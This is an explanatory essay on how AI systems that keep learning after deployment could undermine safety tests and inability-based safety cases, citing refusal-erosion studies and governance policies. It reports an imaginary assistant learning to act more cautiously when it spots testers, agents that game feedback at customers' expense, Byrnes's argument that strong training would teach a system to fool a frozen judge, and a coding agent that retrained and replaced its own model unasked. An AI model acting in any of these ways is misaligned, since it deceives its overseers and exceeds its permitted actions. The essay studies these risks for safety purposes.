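In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn details and preferences on the job as well as a person does. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on an earlier date. Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to automate AI research first and then solve the problem within months.

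The lack of a solution so far does little to show which of these forecasts is better. If we assume the chance of a solution is the same every year until one arrives, Patel's forecast implies an 87% chance of no solution by now, and Kokotajlo's implies 74%. Kokotajlo expected little progress before research was automated, so the wait is even less surprising under his forecast.

His scenario *AI 2027* also describes intermediate steps. Developers fine-tune a model on data from its work, first every week and later every day, and a clumsy version of continual learning arrives in early 2027. Cursor already retrains more often than that, but it does so for one programming product and pools the lessons from all its users.

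## What learning during deployment would mean for catastrophic risk

A developer can argue that a powerful model is safe to release because safeguards will stop people from misusing it. The developer can also argue that even without safeguards, the model couldn't help cause a catastrophe because it lacks an ability the task requires. This is called an *inability argument*, and companies have relied heavily on it. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company had until then been confident that its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations. A system that learned the abilities it lacked would undermine that kind of evidence.

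### How an inability argument expires

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety Cases* (2024) breaks an inability argument into steps, of which these matter most here:

1. Testers identify ways in which users or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe.
2. They design simpler tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans.
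3. The system fails the tasks, even after fine-tuning meant to bring out any ability it has.
4. It will go on failing them as it learns, or as people modify it, during deployment.

Step 4 needs separate evidence if the model learns during use. If the model's weights are fixed, step 4 mostly follows from step 3, although a better harness can still make the model more capable.

The fine-tuning in step 3 provides some of that evidence, because the testers have tried to teach the system the task. Suppose they gave it the equivalent of 500 hours of practice and it still failed. A single deployed copy that spent an hour a week on related work would take almost ten years to get as much practice. But if 1,000 such copies pooled what they learned, they would pass 500 hours in half a week. After that, the test would no longer show that the system can't do the task.

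A model that keeps learning could become less safe through ordinary use. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described how CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant, might change after passing its safety tests. CodeBot learns more about attacking software from security researchers who discuss flaws for legitimate reasons. Many users who object to its refusals also have legitimate reasons, and training on user satisfaction gradually teaches it to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and respond to them more cautiously. After six months, the original test results no longer describe the model accurately, although nobody has attacked it. Transformer reported that the computer scientist Yejin Choi made the same point at Davos, saying that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that keep learning.

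Inability arguments are getting harder to make even for models with fixed weights. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling out that the model had reached it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability but that most later ones could not.

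### What harmless memories do to refusals

Agents that save notes already change during use, and this can make them less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories of harmless tasks, such as ordinary work on websites, and then made harmful requests. All seven carried out more of these requests than they did without the memories. On one test of web agents, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o.

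In a related run, memories raised GPT-4o's rate to 51%, while extra instructions of the same length left it at 38%, so prompt length does not explain the increase. Zhao and colleagues think the content of the memories does, because records of how to get things done encourage an agent to act even when it should refuse. Adding memories of refusals reduced the problem, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests.

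*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in a programming agent that wrote strategies for itself during three rounds of ordinary software tasks. Afterwards, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful programming requests, down from 99.4%, and carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

They also wrote memories for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, recording what the agent had done before and the feedback it received. In one example, refunds had earned good feedback, so the agent offered a refund the customer hadn't asked for. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of 2025 repeated what had worked before at the expense of the customer or the company. The researchers chose the memories, so this figure doesn't show how often this would happen in practice, and newer models may do it less often.

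### Safety after ordinary fine-tuning

Later training that changes a model's weights can also overwrite its safety training, because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) addresses this by treating safety training as the first task in a sequence and protecting it with methods against catastrophic forgetting.

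Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained small models on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They tried all six orders. On average, the share of harmful requests that the models carried out rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama 3 and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral.

They then tested two ways of using 500 stored examples to protect the safety training. Replay trains the model on safe answers to these examples alongside each new task. Distillation keeps the model's probabilities on the examples close to the original model's. The table gives averages for three of the six orders. The "harmless" requests resemble harmful ones.

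| | Mistral: harmful requests carried out | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama 3: harmful requests carried out | Llama 3: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Three tasks, no protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

Replay made both models very safe, but it also led Mistral to refuse most of the harmless requests. Distillation kept each model near its starting point, so Mistral still carried out almost half the harmful requests. All the versions did about equally well on the three new tasks, so a customer who checked only task performance would not have noticed these differences.

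Other results are more reassuring. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless datasets, one dataset at a time, and asked each resulting model 1,840 safety questions. Safety generally got worse early in training and then recovered. Both models with eight billion weights finished about as safe as they had started. An automatic judge had also marked many meaningless one-letter answers as unsafe, so some apparent losses of safety may be losses of coherence.

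Studies of medical models also conflict. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the rate of unsafe responses rose from 1.6% for Llama 3.1 to 61.2% for a medical version called UltraMedical, but only to 4.8% for another medical version. Yet in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical training consistently improved safety. It seems ordinary training can seriously damage a model's safety, but a developer can't tell whether it has without testing that model, preferably on more than one benchmark.

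Small losses could also add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that losing 1% of a system's safety in each generation, too little for most monitoring to catch, would remove about 40% after 50 generations. At 1% per correction, our programmer's 500 corrections would remove more than 99%. Real losses are less regular. Mistral, for example, sometimes became safer again after a later task. But a developer that compared each version only with the previous one could approve every step of a long decline, so it should also compare each version with the original.

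### Whether dangerous abilities arrive together

Dangerous abilities now arrive at different times, so people can learn from problems with one before the next appears. Whether this would continue with an AI that learns fast depends on how long it takes to close each gap.

Suppose a catastrophic plan requires four abilities that a system lacks on the day it becomes able to learn quickly, and that the system has access to all the practice it needs. The number four is made up.

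| Missing ability | Practice needed | Time if each gap closes at its own pace |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | 1,000 ten-minute trials | 1 week |
| Winning strangers' trust | 10 two-week exchanges | 5 months |
| Running a laboratory | 6 two-month experiments | 1 year |
| Planning over long periods | 3 one-year projects | 3 years |

If instead every gap closed soon after fast learning arrived, the system might have all four abilities within a week or two. The developer might still be investigating the first ability when the last one appeared, and the developer's safeguards would have to work the first time against a combination of abilities nobody had seen before.

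If each gap closed at its own pace, people would have almost five months between the first ability and the second, and two years between the third and the fourth. In that time, they could repair vulnerable software, restrict access to the system or stop it from learning. This assumes they notice the early problems and still control the system, but a developer can't recall weights that the public has already downloaded.

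The objections about feedback and physical delay make the longer period more likely, but a cluster of computer skills would probably come at the start. That cluster could be dangerous enough by itself if it included attacks on essential software. It could also include AI research, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that automating AI research could make all the other threats the policy covers develop very quickly. Better AI research might reduce the number of laboratory experiments a system needed, though each would still take two months. People could also supply a missing ability, so the slowest gap to close is not a reliable barrier.

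### Byrnes's argument about goals

Steven Byrnes thinks that enough open-ended learning, the kind that lets people invent new sciences without outside help, would also change a system's goals. He doubts that language models can learn this way, so his argument is about what would follow if they could.

Such a system would keep producing new ideas, and some process would have to decide which ones to train into its weights. Byrnes argues that if this process kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate until the whole system went wrong. The process would therefore have to select ideas by their results, which amounts to training the system to achieve an objective. Language models behave decently largely because they learned from human writing. As training on results continued, the influence of that writing would fade, until the system pursued its objective ruthlessly.

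A researcher who debated this with Byrnes suggested mixing in further *character training*, which teaches a model to follow stated values, to keep that training's influence from becoming negligible. The system could also judge new lessons by its existing values. People do this when they work hard towards a goal but notice that their success is harming something they care about more.

Byrnes replied that character training works because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually behave honestly afterward. If they always lied after promising this, the same training would produce a liar. The further the weights move from what they learned from human writing, the less reason there is to expect character training to work. A developer could have a separate, frozen model judge the system's character. But Byrnes expects that strong training against a fixed judge would teach the system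 to fool it, while weak training would eventually fail to correct the drift. His opponent still thought it more likely than not that continued character training would keep the systems good, though with less confidence about superintelligence.

Byrnes's argument is strongest for a system that does the equivalent of centuries of learning. A few months of learning a firm's folders and clients would probably barely dilute what a model learned from trillions of words. The argument also assumes that the objective leaves out most human values. Developers can reward honest methods as well as good results, but only as far as they can detect dishonest ones. No experiment has tested the full claim, but the agent that gave unnecessary refunds shows on a small scale how learning from feedback can favour what earns praise over what people want.

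### Ways to keep safety tests valid

A developer could let a system learn but release the new version only after it passes tests. Cursor does something like this with its programming models, sometimes every five hours. Full tests for catastrophic abilities could take much longer, so customers would lose some of the benefit of fast learning. If 10,000 firms each updated their own copy weekly, the developer would also have 10,000 versions to test every week. It could run quick automatic tests on all of them and save the full tests for those that had changed in worrying ways.

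Testing each version wouldn't catch changes to an agent's notes, which take effect immediately. Testing would also fail if an agent could release new weights by itself. In controlled experiments described in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model that powered future copies of itself, although nobody had told it to.

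The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, with automatic retesting if it exceeds them. These limits could catch a general decline in refusals, but they are less suited to catching new abilities. A model that learned the one missing step in a dangerous plan might behave as before on nearly every other request, while a model that learned a new language would change much more.

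The initiative also hopes that researchers will learn to check whether the mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results show how difficult this could be. They tracked a pattern of activations associated with refusing. In Mistral, distillation left the pattern almost unchanged, yet the model carried out 46.7% of harmful requests. Replay changed the pattern much more, but the model carried out only 1.0%. Checking this pattern alone would have wrongly suggested that distillation preserved refusals better than replay. The initiative also proposes separating stable parts of a model, which handle safety, from parts that learn. But freezing some weights doesn't guarantee that the model behaves the same once others have changed.

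Logs of what a system learned would help investigators trace a problem, and saved copies would let the developer restore an earlier version. Both help only after someone notices a problem, so they would be much more useful if dangerous abilities arrived over several years than if they arrived all at once.

Repeated evaluation is necessary in either case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative worries that a system would learn from the tests. A developer can prevent this by testing a copy of the system and then deleting that copy, though the deployed system might still learn elsewhere what tests look like.

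The tests also have to account for what models could learn before the next test. A developer that tests monthly could give one copy as much practice on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task as all the deployed copies together might get in two months. If the copy still failed, there would be reason to trust the inability argument until the next test. Choosing the right margin is hard even for models that don't learn during use. An early version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a safety buffer for a sixfold scale-up, but in October 2024 the company acknowledged that its techniques could not confidently predict such buffers.

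### What current rules require when a model changes

Companies mostly write their policies on the assumption that a model becomes more capable when they release a new version. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose main risks it has already analysed. A model that improved gradually during use might never trigger that analysis. If its score on some dangerous task rose by 2% a week, it would be 29% higher after three months and 67% higher after six. The regular report should cover the change, but perhaps only months after it happened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls these reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

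OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a system that reaches its "High" level of capability, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. But a system that reached this level by learning during deployment would already be in use. OpenAI does promise to keep reassessing its safeguards, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and EU rules, covers models after deployment.

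The EU AI Act deals with continued learning more directly. For high-risk uses such as hiring, Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes from continued learning if the provider specified them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. These duties don't apply yet. For the most capable general-purpose models, companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to update the safety reports they give regulators if a material change in a model's capabilities undermines their case for its safety. This would cover a model that gradually learned something dangerous if the company detected the change.
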